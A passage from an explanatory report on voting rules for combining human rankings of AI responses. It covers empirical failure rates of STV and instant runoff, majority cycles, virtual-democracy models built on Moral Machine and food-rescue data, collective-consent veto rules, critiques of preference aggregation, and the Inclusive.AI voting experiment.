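| A winner would have lost if some voters had ranked them higher | 23 (2.1%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| A loser would have won if some voters had ranked them lower | 17 (1.6%) | 2 (1.1%) |
| Some voters would have got a better result by not voting | 39 (3.6%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Some voters would have got a better result by abandoning their favourite | – | 7 (3.8%) |
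| The Condorcet winner lost | – | 2 (1.1%) |
| A candidate would have won a seat if there had been fewer seats | 9 (0.8%) | – |

Some elections appear in several rows. In total, 62 of the Scottish elections (5.7 per cent) and eight of the American ones (4.4 per cent) had at least one of these failures. Most of the figures are minimums, because the programs that searched for suitable sets of ballots could have missed some.

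A single ballot can produce a worse result for the voter who cast it. In the seventh ward of the Shetland Islands in 2017, one voter ranked Campbell first, Valente second and Westlake fifth. Campbell reached the quota of 299 votes exactly, and Westlake later beat Valente to the last of the four seats. Without that ballot, Campbell would have reached the quota one round later, other candidates' surpluses would have transferred differently, and Valente would have finished ahead of Westlake by 270.34 votes to 270.22.

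The last row of the table matters for a developer who uses STV to write a constitution. In one ward of East Dunbartonshire, the Labour Party won none of the four seats but would have won one if there had been only three. Similarly, extending a list of principles from three to four could remove one of the original three.

The best-known American case is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's U.S. House seat. Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, preferred to Sarah Palin by 101,229 votes to 63,621 and to Mary Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558. But he had the fewest first choices, so he was eliminated and Peltola won. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola, would have won.

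The other American election in which the Condorcet winner lost was the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. A Borda count among the final three candidates would have elected the Condorcet winner in both elections, whether unranked candidates get no points or share the remaining points, but voters might have filled in their ballots differently under that rule.

Alaska also provides a rare test of strategic voting. The same three candidates stood again three months later, along with a fourth who received less than 2 per cent of the vote. Palin's supporters now had good evidence that they could keep Peltola out only by switching to Begich. Palin still got about 5,000 more votes than Begich, and Peltola won again, this time as the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that instant runoff can be manipulated in theory but hardly at all in practice.

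Strategic voting can also be difficult because the right number of voters must take part. In a 2008 election in Pierce County, Washington, supporters of Bunney could have elected Goings, whom they preferred to the winner, McCarthy, if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had ranked Goings first. If fewer had done so, Goings would still have been eliminated, and if more had, Bunney would have been eliminated instead of McCarthy.

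A much more common problem was that incomplete ballots left the winner with less than half of all the votes cast, because many voters had ranked neither of the last two candidates. This happened in 95 of the 182 American elections: 57 of the 72 where voters were not allowed to rank every candidate, and 38 of the other 110. Voters who can rank as many candidates as they like often stop early, and Bardal and colleagues report that only 13 per cent of the ballots in their Scottish data are complete. A developer can ask evaluators to rank every response, but may then get careless rankings near the bottom.

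*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections. The versions differ in how they treat incomplete ballots and how many points they give for each place. Depending on the version, a candidate with a majority of first choices rarely or never lost, although this is theoretically possible. But voters could gain more often than under instant runoff by not ranking their favourite first or by ranking fewer candidates.

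All these averages include many one-sided contests. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an earlier study of 135 instant-runoff elections, in which only one winner could have lost by being ranked higher. That is 0.7 per cent of the elections, but one in 13 of those with three competitive candidates. In theoretical models where each of the top three candidates has more than a quarter of the first choices, the estimated rate of this failure ranges from 10 to 51 per cent and is highest in near three-way ties.

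### Majority cycles

Cycles are also rare in large political elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner.

| Source of ballots | Number of votes held | Share without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 0.4% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1.3% |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0% |
| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | 26.4% |

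The internet polls were much smaller than the elections. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options. Many of the polls without one may have had a tie rather than a cycle, since a small group can easily split evenly between two options.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two cases in a collection that includes political votes, sports results and city rankings. Overall, 86 per cent of its elections had a Condorcet winner, and another 8 per cent had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to some other option, which requires a cycle. For the city rankings, the shares were 37, 28 and 35 per cent. So cycles can be common in some ranking data, though they are rare in elections.

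Strategic voting may hide cycles in election ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, avoided much of this problem by using surveys that asked people to rate parties or candidates from 0 to 10. They converted the ratings into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,700 respondents per election. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups.

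Their result allows for elections with no clear majority favourite. They cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. Every election had at least one party that no other party beat, but most had no party that strictly beat all the others.

Instant runoff can fail to elect a Condorcet winner even when there is one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 ranked-choice elections, of which 13 had no Condorcet winner. In another 52, the Condorcet winner would have lost under instant runoff however many rankings the rules allowed. In these data, it was therefore four times as common for a Condorcet winner to lose as for there to be none.

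One of the two American cycles occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the instant runoff and would also have won under ranked pairs. The Borda count would have elected Resnick by 2.5 points if the candidates a voter left unranked shared the remaining points. A maximal lottery would have given Hutchinson a 62 per cent chance of winning, Manigo 33 per cent and Resnick 5 per cent.

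The choice among the standard majority rules mattered less. Todd and Volić compared ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, on all 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. The three rules agreed in every election except two that had ties. Todd and Volić's own rule, BallotRank, which adapts the PageRank algorithm for web pages, agreed with the other three in only six elections. BallotRank uses the sizes of all the majorities rather than only the ones that decide the cycle.

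### Measuring how badly a rule fails

Counting failures gives a trivial violation of one of Arrow's conditions the same weight as a serious one. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) instead scores how well a rule meets two of the conditions on a particular set of ballots.

The first score concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers remove one option, run the rule again, and count how many pairs among the remaining options have changed order. They repeat this for every option. With m options, the score is

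σ_IIA = 1 − (total number of changed pairs) / (m · (m − 1)(m − 2)/2)

A score of 1 means that removing an option never changes the order of the others, and 0 means that it always reverses their order completely.

The second score, σ_U, extends unanimity to ordinary majorities. For each pair of options, the researchers find the share of voters who agree with the order in the rule's ranking. M is the smallest of these shares. σ_U is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. It is 0 if the ranking contradicts a unanimous preference, and 1 if it contradicts no majority.

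The 23-evaluator example gives these scores:

| Rule | Ranking | σ_IIA | σ_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | CBA | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Instant runoff | ABC | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Ranked pairs | BCA | 0.67 | 0.92 |

For instance, only ten of the 23 evaluators agree with the Borda ranking's order of C and B, so σ_U is 10/13. Removing A reverses the order of C and B, and removing C reverses the order of A and B, so the Borda count preserves the order of only one of the three pairs, A and C.

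Sana and colleagues found a different result when they applied the scores to 1,070 real Scottish elections. They compared the Borda count with STV and with three rules that give one point to each voter's first choice, to each of their top two choices, or to each of their top three. The Borda count most often had the highest value on both scores. In one Renfrewshire ward, it scored 0.93 for σ_IIA and 1.00 for σ_U, compared with 0.73 and 0.44 for STV. The 0.44 means that STV ranked one candidate above another although only about 31 per cent of voters agreed with that order.

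The comparison is somewhat unfair to STV, which is designed to choose a group of winners rather than a ranking. Sana and colleagues had to build its ranking from the order in which candidates won seats or dropped out. They also note that stability and agreement with majorities can conflict with proportional representation, the main reason for using STV.

The test also left out the Borda count's strongest rivals. Sana and colleagues proved that a rule that discards the narrowest majorities until the rest fit into a ranking always gives the highest possible σ_U, so the Borda count can at best equal it on this measure.

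The Borda count again did best on artificial ballots drawn from a model of the Bradley–Terry type. The researchers varied how much stronger some candidates were than others, and generated 100 elections of 1,000 ballots for each setting. These data are closer to what standard reward training assumes, but that makes them a weak test of moral disagreement, because if every ballot is a noisy reading of the same scale, there are no opposed groups to reconcile.

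### The Borda count in Kiribati and Nauru

Recounting STV ballots by the Borda method can't show how people would vote if they knew the Borda count would decide the result. The political scientist Benjamin Reilly described some evidence from two Pacific states in *Social Choice in the South Seas* (2002).

In Kiribati, members of parliament used a Borda count to nominate presidential candidates, and the public then chose among those nominees. Reilly reported that members buried strong rivals, ranking them low to hurt their chances, and put forward extra candidates for tactical reasons. An extra candidate gives a faction someone harmless to rank above a rival. As a result, politicians with wide public support could fail to reach the public ballot.

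Since 1971, Nauru has elected its parliament with a related rule, under which a first choice is worth one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. This reduces the reward for burying a rival, because moving a rival from second place to third removes only a sixth of the value of a first choice, compared with half under a Borda count with three options. But the rule also gives more weight to first choices, so compromise options benefit less. With the 23 evaluators, B would win with about 14.7 points, while C, the Borda winner, would get 13.8 and A 13.7.

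Kiribati's members of parliament knew one another, cared about the result and could plan their rankings together. A small expert panel ranking a few published principles would have similar opportunities to coordinate, while thousands of anonymous evaluators with randomly assigned prompts would not.

### Quadratic voting in practice

Quadratic voting has been studied less, and most of the evidence concerns how people fill in the ballot rather than whether the best option wins. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to set priorities among more than 100 spending bills, with 100 credits per member. A bill on equal pay came first, with 60 votes. The members got a usable ranking, but there is no independent measure of how much they cared about each bill to check it against.

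Taiwan has used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, a public competition for projects that address social problems. Each participant gets 99 points, one short of the 100 needed to buy ten votes for one project. Someone who buys nine votes for a favourite has 18 points left, enough for four votes on a second project and one vote on each of two others. The 99-point limit encourages people to look at more projects, so a wide spread of votes is partly a result of the design.

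Survey experiments provide a better comparison. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people to answer policy questions either on a rating scale or by quadratic voting, with a budget of credits. Many people using the rating scale chose the most extreme answers. With quadratic voting, answers were spread more evenly around the middle, and the researchers concluded that it gave a clearer picture of those with the strongest views. However, a budget prevents people from giving an extreme answer to every question, so some of this difference would appear even if they allocated their credits carelessly.

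In two randomised experiments with online workers, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021) compared survey answers with choices that had real consequences. Quadratic voting matched those choices more closely than a rating scale did, provided people had enough credits. This supports the claim that the ballots contain information about strength of preference, but it doesn't show that votes are proportional to what people stand to gain, which the efficiency proofs require.

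### Choosing a rule by its consistency

A developer could also let the data decide which rule to use. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing the rule whose results would change least if different people had voted. They call their method Aggregation by Consistency, and it works as follows:

1. Draw up a list of acceptable rules.
2. Split the evaluators at random into two groups.
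3. Apply each rule to both groups and count the pairs of options on which its two rankings disagree. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half a disagreement.
4. Repeat the split many times and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

The penalty for ties prevents a rule from appearing consistent by declaring every option tied. Acceptable rules must also treat all options alike and all evaluators alike, which excludes a rule that always returns the same ranking regardless of the ballots.

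Berker and colleagues give reward training as one reason for the method, since a small pool of evaluators represents a whole society and the model should not depend on who happened to be recruited. They also draw on peer review experiments that the machine learning conference NeurIPS ran in 2014 and 2021, in which two panels judged the same papers and disagreed on more than half of those accepted. In tests on artificial rankings with a known correct order, the method chose the rule that was statistically best at recovering that order, when such a rule was available.

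The method would make it harder for a developer to choose a rule because of who wins under it, but the developer still decides which rules are on the list. A consistent rule can also be unfair. For example, a rule that always sides with the same majority will give nearly the same ranking in both halves of a large panel. Splitting the evaluators at random doesn't show how much the result depends on which responses the developer sampled, but the developer could test that separately by splitting the responses too.

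### From elections to training data

The low failure rates come from elections with thousands of voters and a few well-known candidates. An evaluation panel for a single prompt resembles the small internet polls more closely. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of its non-political polls with at least ten votes, and in 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. Larger panels would probably remove many of the ties and cycles, but a developer who pays for 300 judgements on each prompt can afford fewer prompts.

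Candidates in elections also try to differ from one another, whereas a language model often produces several versions of the same answer. People who find two responses equally good will split almost evenly between them, so close contests will be more common in training data than in politics. Instant runoff fails most often in close contests. Political preferences tend to follow one or two lines of conflict, which Barbaro and Kurella suggest is why cycles are so rare. The same may be true of views on assisted dying, but perhaps not of views on how a chatbot should phrase its answer.

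Even a low failure rate can matter when every prompt is a separate vote. If a developer used STV to merge rankings for 10,000 prompts and failures occurred at the Scottish rate, then on about 210 prompts a response could lose because people ranked it higher. The reward model learns from all the prompts together, so it might average out these errors if they were scattered at random, but it would be less likely to if they were concentrated on divisive subjects.

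Voters and evaluators also have different motives. Voters care who wins, and they learn the result. Paid evaluators usually label responses for strangers and rarely see how their labels affect the model, so they have little reason to vote strategically or to read two long answers carefully. Hurried evaluators may pick the longer or more confident answer, and if most of them do, the Borda count, STV and majority rules will all favour those answers.

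## Tests in which models of people vote on moral decisions

A developer can't ask thousands of people to vote each time a user raises a new moral question, so virtual democracy predicts their votes. The developer collects some choices from each person, fits a model of that person's preferences, and has the models vote on each new case under an ordinary voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose a version of this for chatbots, which would predict how different people would rate a chatbot's responses. Most tests have concerned self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations, where a short list of features can describe each option.

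### Averaging 1.3 million models

The largest test used data from the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18.3 million of these choices from 1.3 million people. It described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many girls, male executives or dogs were among them.

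The first step is learning. Each person i gets a list of weights βᵢ, one for each feature, and the model predicts that the person prefers outcome x to outcome z with probability

Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as the Bradley–Terry formula. The fit finds the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

In the next step, summarisation, the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single list, β̄, because a car can't run 1.3 million models in the split second it has to react. In the final step, aggregation, the car chooses the available outcome with the highest score, β̄ · x.

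This last step doesn't appear to use a voting rule, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that many rules would give the same answer. The averaged model implies a probability for every ranking of the outcomes, and they treated each probability as the share of a population that holds that ranking. If x scores higher than z, any ranking with x above z is at least as common as the same ranking with x and z swapped. A monotonic rule that treats all options alike therefore can't choose z without also choosing x. The Borda count and the Copeland rule meet both conditions, so they choose the highest-scoring outcome. Instant runoff is not monotonic, but it would choose the same outcome, because the lowest-scoring outcome left in each round has the fewest first choices.

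The rules give the same result because averaging has already removed the disagreements that would make their results differ. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −2, so the average is −0.2. If x has one unit of this feature and z has none, the averaged model picks z. But the individual models together predict that people would choose x 51 per cent of the time, so a vote among them picks x.

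To see how often this happens in the real data, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. The comparison doesn't show whether the models choose as the 1.3 million people would, because nobody knows how those people would vote on a new case.

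The models of individual people may be inaccurate. In a simulation with 20 features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per person found the right Borda winner 74.6 per cent of the time, and those fitted to 100 did so 88.2 per cent of the time. Fourteen comparisons are too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out when the models were averaged, and cited later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. However, the weights that Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted to choices in trolley problems predicted only 60 per cent of people's other choices.

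Averaging also doesn't cancel errors that most people share. The features include gender and profession, so a common prejudice about whose life matters would remain. The features omit the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car's software would have to account for. The researchers acknowledged both problems and proposed using the system only after technical ways to avoid the crash and any legal rules had failed to settle the matter.

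### Why prediction errors favour the Borda count

When there are few voters and no hurry, the developer can consult every model separately, so the choice of rule matters again. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines which rules would give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

They assumed that each person has a true ranking and that the model's prediction is a noisy copy of it. If the two rankings disagree on d pairs of options, the probability of that prediction is proportional to φ^d. When φ is close to 0, the predictions are almost always right, and when it is close to 1, they are almost random. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. It normally describes many people's errors about one true ranking, but here each person has their own.

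If two options' average true scores are far enough apart, the probability that errors reverse them in the Borda order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The developer can make ε as small as desired by requiring a larger gap. The proof works because a typical error moves an option only a few places on a ballot, which changes its Borda score by a few points. Large errors are rare, and many of them would have to shift the scores in the same direction to change the result.

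Majority contests are more sensitive to prediction errors, because swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot moves a whole vote from one to the other. Suppose 100 people rank ten options. Sixty put X first and Y second, while the other 40 put Y first and X last. X beats every other option by 60 to 40. If φ is 0.5, the models order neighbouring options correctly two thirds of the time, so about 20 of the 60 predictions put Y above X. The models almost never reverse X and Y for the other 40 people, who rank them nine places apart, so Y wins the predicted contest by about 60 to 40.

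Kahng and colleagues used ballots of this kind to prove that errors can reverse even large majorities under the Copeland rule, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and the Kemeny rule. Adding voters doesn't help, because the errors consistently favour Y.

The example also shows the limits of the argument. On the true rankings, Y has an average Borda score of 8.4 and X has 5.4, so the Borda count picks Y with or without errors. It is stable here because it already disagrees with the majority on the true rankings. A developer who thinks the Condorcet winner should win has no reason to value this stability. For that developer, the lesson is that the models must be very accurate on options that people rank close together.

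Simulations with 100 voters and 40 options supported the theorem. When φ was 0.3 or less, no pair of options changed places in the Borda order. With more noise, pairs with close scores sometimes swapped, but swaps quickly became rarer as the gap between the scores grew. The simulations didn't include the majority rules, so they don't show how large the Borda count's advantage would be on ordinary ballots. Both the theorem and the simulations assume that the models' errors are independent. If every model lacks a feature that people care about, the errors will be similar and adding voters won't correct them.

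### Models that allocate donated food

This research came out of a working system at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries and housing authorities, should receive each donation of food. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) helped the people involved build models that would vote on these decisions. The participants were six donors, eight recipients, six volunteers who deliver the food, and three employees.

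Participants compared pairs of potential recipients for a donation. They saw seven features of each, including its distance from the donor and when it last received a donation. Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. For each new donation, every model ranks the potential recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations. The participants themselves decided how much weight each of the four groups should have.

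Kahng and colleagues also chose the Borda count because it is easy to explain. When someone clicks on a recommended organisation, the system shows its average position in each group's rankings, and a reader who knows the group weights can use these averages to calculate its score. It also lists features on which the organisation stands out, such as a short driving distance. Ranked pairs or STV would need a longer explanation, because an organisation's result could depend on a chain of contests or eliminations among the others.

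According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part improved procedural fairness. This is better evidence for virtual democracy than the Moral Machine study, because the voters knew the subject and answered enough questions for their models to be tested. But the task was also easier to model, since a few measurable features cover much of what matters about a delivery. Answers about assisted dying can differ in ways that no short list of features captures. Participants' confidence in their own models also doesn't show that the combined decisions are right.

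### Moral principles as voters

One person can be divided in much the same way as a population. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces what philosophers call moral or normative uncertainty. One response is to choose the option with the greatest expected choice-worthiness:

EC(x) = Σ_t C(t) · V_t(x)

Here C(t) is the person's credence in theory t, or how probable they think it is, and V_t(x) is how good option x is according to that theory. Someone who thinks eating animals is probably harmless but possibly a grave wrong may therefore have reason to avoid meat. But the theories' values need a common scale, just as different people's utilities do when they are added up.

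In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill treated uncertainty between moral theories as a voting problem. Each theory is a voter whose weight matches a person's credence in it, and a Borda count combines the theories' rankings. The 23 ballots can represent one person's credences. This person has a credence of 9/23, or 39 per cent, in the theory that ranks the responses BCA, and divides the rest among four other theories. They would pick B, which declines to discuss the ethics of assisted dying, if they followed only their most probable theory. C, which surveys the arguments, wins the Borda count because the theories that rank it first or second have more combined credence.

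*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to the choices of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 Moral Machine dilemmas. It turned moral theories into six simple principles. Under three of them, the car should save as many sentient beings, human lives or years of human life as possible. Under another, it should sacrifice its passengers rather than pedestrians, and a variant adds that it should not swerve when that sacrifice is impossible. Under the last, it should protect pedestrians who are crossing legally.

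For each person, the researchers calculated the share of choices that clearly followed each principle. They averaged these shares across the population and gave each principle a proportional number of delegates in an imaginary parliament of 100. In each dilemma, delegates could give an outcome 1, 0 or −1 points, using 0 when their principle had no clear implication. The researchers compared this form of the Borda count with a majority vote and with "my favourite theory", under which the largest group of delegates decides alone.

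Suppose 40 delegates favour one outcome, two groups of 25 and 20 favour the other, and the remaining 15 have no view. "My favourite theory" picks the outcome favoured by the largest group, the 40, while the Borda count picks the one favoured by the other 45. With only two outcomes, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote among the delegates who have a view. Any difference between the Borda count and majority voting in this study must therefore come from how they treat delegates without a view, so it is little evidence of how the two rules would compare with three or more options.

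The Borda count's decisions appeared to satisfy more principles on average, but the number varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six. Kuilman and colleagues did not claim that it was significantly better. They argued that the average matters less than whether the car behaves acceptably in unusual cases. For example, a car that must not harm bystanders might avoid a bystander by driving into the ground floor of a crowded building. A system might also learn to treat anyone halfway across the road as crossing legally, in which case the delegates for the principle about legal crossing would no longer be voting for that principle.

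The researchers gave no delegates to virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, because they could not turn it into a rule that the data could test. They warned that people with holistic moral attitudes would be poorly represented for the same reason. The method for allocating seats creates another bias, because clones are a problem among voters as well as among options. Dividing one theory into several versions can give it more delegates, since a choice that saves more people can count towards all three principles about saving lives.

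### Combining whole value systems

A developer can also combine people's values before any particular case arises. The average of the Moral Machine weights is one example, and other kinds of average treat outliers differently. Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed in 2022 to choose the combined value system that minimises a total of the form

Σᵢ |w − wᵢ|^p

where wᵢ is the weight that person i gives to a value and w is the combined weight. Suppose five people give caution weights of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10. At p = 1, the best combined weight is the median, 3. At p = 2, it is the mean, 4. As p grows, it approaches 6, the midpoint between the two extremes, which makes the largest disagreement with any one person as small as possible.

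The choice of p is therefore a moral choice between minimising total disagreement and protecting the person who disagrees most. A high p also gives one extremist a lot of influence, since changing the 10 to 20 would raise the midpoint from 6 to 11. The approach assumes that people's weights are on the same scale and that "caution" means the same thing to everyone.

### Where to draw a line

Sometimes a developer needs to know which responses are acceptable rather than which is best. A random dictatorship, for instance, is safe only if someone first removes the dangerous responses. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues studied rules for this decision, which they call collective consent, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). Each person ranks or rates the options and also marks which are acceptable. The rule can accept any number of options, including all or none.

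They identify three reasons to exclude an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority.
- A clearly better option is available, for example one that everybody accepts.

A simple majority threshold does not protect minorities, so Dong and colleagues adapted Hervé Moulin's idea that a group can veto a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. Under their disapproval veto core, a group of s people out of n can block option c if none of them finds c acceptable and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to c.

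Suppose each of the 23 evaluators accepts their top two responses and rejects the third. A then has 12 acceptances, B has 15 and C has 19, so all three pass a majority threshold. A group can block a response if the share of options it prefers to that response is larger than the share of voters outside the group. The people who reject a response all prefer the other two, which are two thirds of the options. The 11 who reject A can therefore block it, because 52 per cent of voters are outside their group. The eight who reject B can just block it too, because 65 per cent are outside theirs. The four who reject C are too few to block it, so only C remains.

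The disapproval veto core can accept an option that most people reject if its opponents don't agree on enough better ones. The paper's main proposal, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, fixes this by dividing s by the number of people who accept c instead of by n. The fewer people accept an option, the easier it is to block, and an option that most people reject can never pass. In the example, if one of B's eight opponents accepted it, the original rule would accept B, but the new rule would still block it, because 7/16 is more than one third. A minority of 20 per cent can always block a quarter of the options under the new rule, compared with a fifth under the original.

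Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five collections of votes, three of which concern moral decisions.

| Subject | Number of votes held | Majority threshold accepted an option that a minority could veto | Disapproval veto core accepted an option with less than half the voters behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
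| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both failures in every test, as the proofs guarantee. The tests therefore show how often the simpler rules fail by these standards, but they can't show that the standards are right. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, the researchers also had to use the weights people gave to different features to infer what they would accept. In the kidney data, people had reported these weights in a survey. The researchers counted a recipient as acceptable to a voter whenever the voter's weights gave that recipient a positive utility, which is a doubtful way to learn whom the voter would refuse to treat.

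The third reason for exclusion needs an extra step of majority comparisons among the remaining options. If there are options that everyone accepts, this step removes all the others. Of the 319 votes on AI responses, 175 had at least one such option. Removing the others would be sensible for a single disputed answer, but it could leave a model with only its most cautious responses. The proofs assume honest ballots, and it is not yet known whether people could gain by marking tolerable options as unacceptable.

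### Whether votes can supply ethics

All these systems treat people's judgements as a guide to what an AI should do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to this use of the Moral Machine data, which researchers collected to describe how people judge dilemmas. Even if most people would spare a doctor before a homeless man, it doesn't follow that a car should. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that their system can make "credible" decisions, but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) similarly objects that a credible decision need not be an ethical one.

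Noothigattu and colleagues reply that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a developer could program, so society's judgement is the best available approximation. They also suggest adding legal and ethical principles over time and using the vote only where these don't settle a case. A ban on choosing victims by gender would then override the fitted weights. This works for principles with wide support, but they don't say who decides which principles can override a vote.

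Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers can't avoid ethical decisions by deferring to society, because society has no single view until somebody has made three choices:

- Standing: whose views count. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most voting systems exclude them. Animals and future generations can't vote at all, though an AI's behaviour may affect them greatly.
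- Measurement: how to find out what those people think. An environmentalist who drives fast would teach a self-driving car to hurry if it copied her driving, but to save energy if it asked her how people should drive.
- Aggregation: how to combine the views. Besides majority cycles, Baum discusses people who hold opposing values that they refuse to trade against anything else.

How people's views are measured can matter as much as the voting rule. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The estimated annual rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes future benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future benefits worth nothing. A developer also can't leave the three choices to the AI, because its answer would depend on whose views it had consulted beforehand and how.

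He finds a further tension in two common defences of voting. One is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them. The other is that crowds make better decisions than individuals, but "better" needs a standard. Using the crowd's own view would be circular, and any other standard is an ethical view the developer has chosen in advance.

Baum's argument shows that a vote can't relieve developers of moral responsibility, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that voting is fair. He accepts that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views. He also points out that a designer who programs a fixed moral theory faces many of the same questions, such as whether future people count, so the objection is not a reason to prefer the designer's own theory to a vote. Developers can also let others make some of these choices. In the food project, participants set the weights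 of the four groups, although somebody still had to decide who the participants were.

Another criticism is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* argues from the assignment of students to schools that participation based on individual preferences may hinder social justice. Parents who rank the available schools can't use the ballot to say that all the schools should be good. Similarly, an evaluator who compares two responses about assisted dying can't propose a third or question whether a chatbot should be giving advice on the subject.

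*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of what people value. It proposes that developers instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these norms. Similarly, a doctor's duties don't come from adding up what each patient wants doctors to do.

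This is a good reason to ask people about roles and principles as well as single responses, and to let them discuss the options before they vote. But the developer also needs a voting rule. If people still disagree after negotiating whether an assistant should ever take a side on assisted dying, the developer must give someone a veto, count votes in some way, or decide alone.

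## Experiments in which people voted on AI behaviour

Few experiments have asked people to vote on how an AI system should behave while also varying the voting rule. The main one used Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss a disputed AI behaviour and then vote on how the developer should respond. OpenAI funded the project through a programme announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The research team also included collaborators from OpenAI, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*.

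### The Inclusive.AI experiment

For *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups that developers seldom consult. The first round had 102 people from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States. Participants considered an image that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". The prompt doesn't mention gender, but image generators often make the nurse a woman and the CEO a man.

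Participants discussed the image with a chatbot and then with one another, and voted on four options:

- keep the current model
- use additional information about the user
- track the user's preferences and apply them
- add specific flags or tags to requests

In the discussions, some people wanted images to match the fact that most nurses are women, while others put fair representation first. They could not vote on that disagreement, because the ballot options covered only ways of adapting images to users or requests, not how a nurse or a CEO should look.

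The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two voting methods and one of two distributions of voting tokens. Under quadratic voting, four tokens give an option two votes. The researchers call the other method ranked voting, but they describe people dividing their tokens among the options, with each token counting as one vote, so "weighted voting" is a clearer name. The experiment doesn't test the Borda count, STV or any majority rule.

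Tokens were either distributed equally or split 20/80, with a fifth of the voters receiving four fifths of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. Under the 20/80 split, each favoured voter has 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary voter. If each voter puts all their tokens on a single option, the favoured fifth cast 80 per cent of the votes under weighted voting but only half under quadratic voting, where 16 times the tokens give four times the votes.

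The table gives the average percentage of tokens that people put on each option. Most rows add up to less than 100, apparently because some people left tokens unspent.

| Voters, method and tokens | Number | Keep model | User information | Track preferences | Tags | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 | Track preferences |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 | Track preferences |
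| Global South, weighted, equal | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 | Track preferences |
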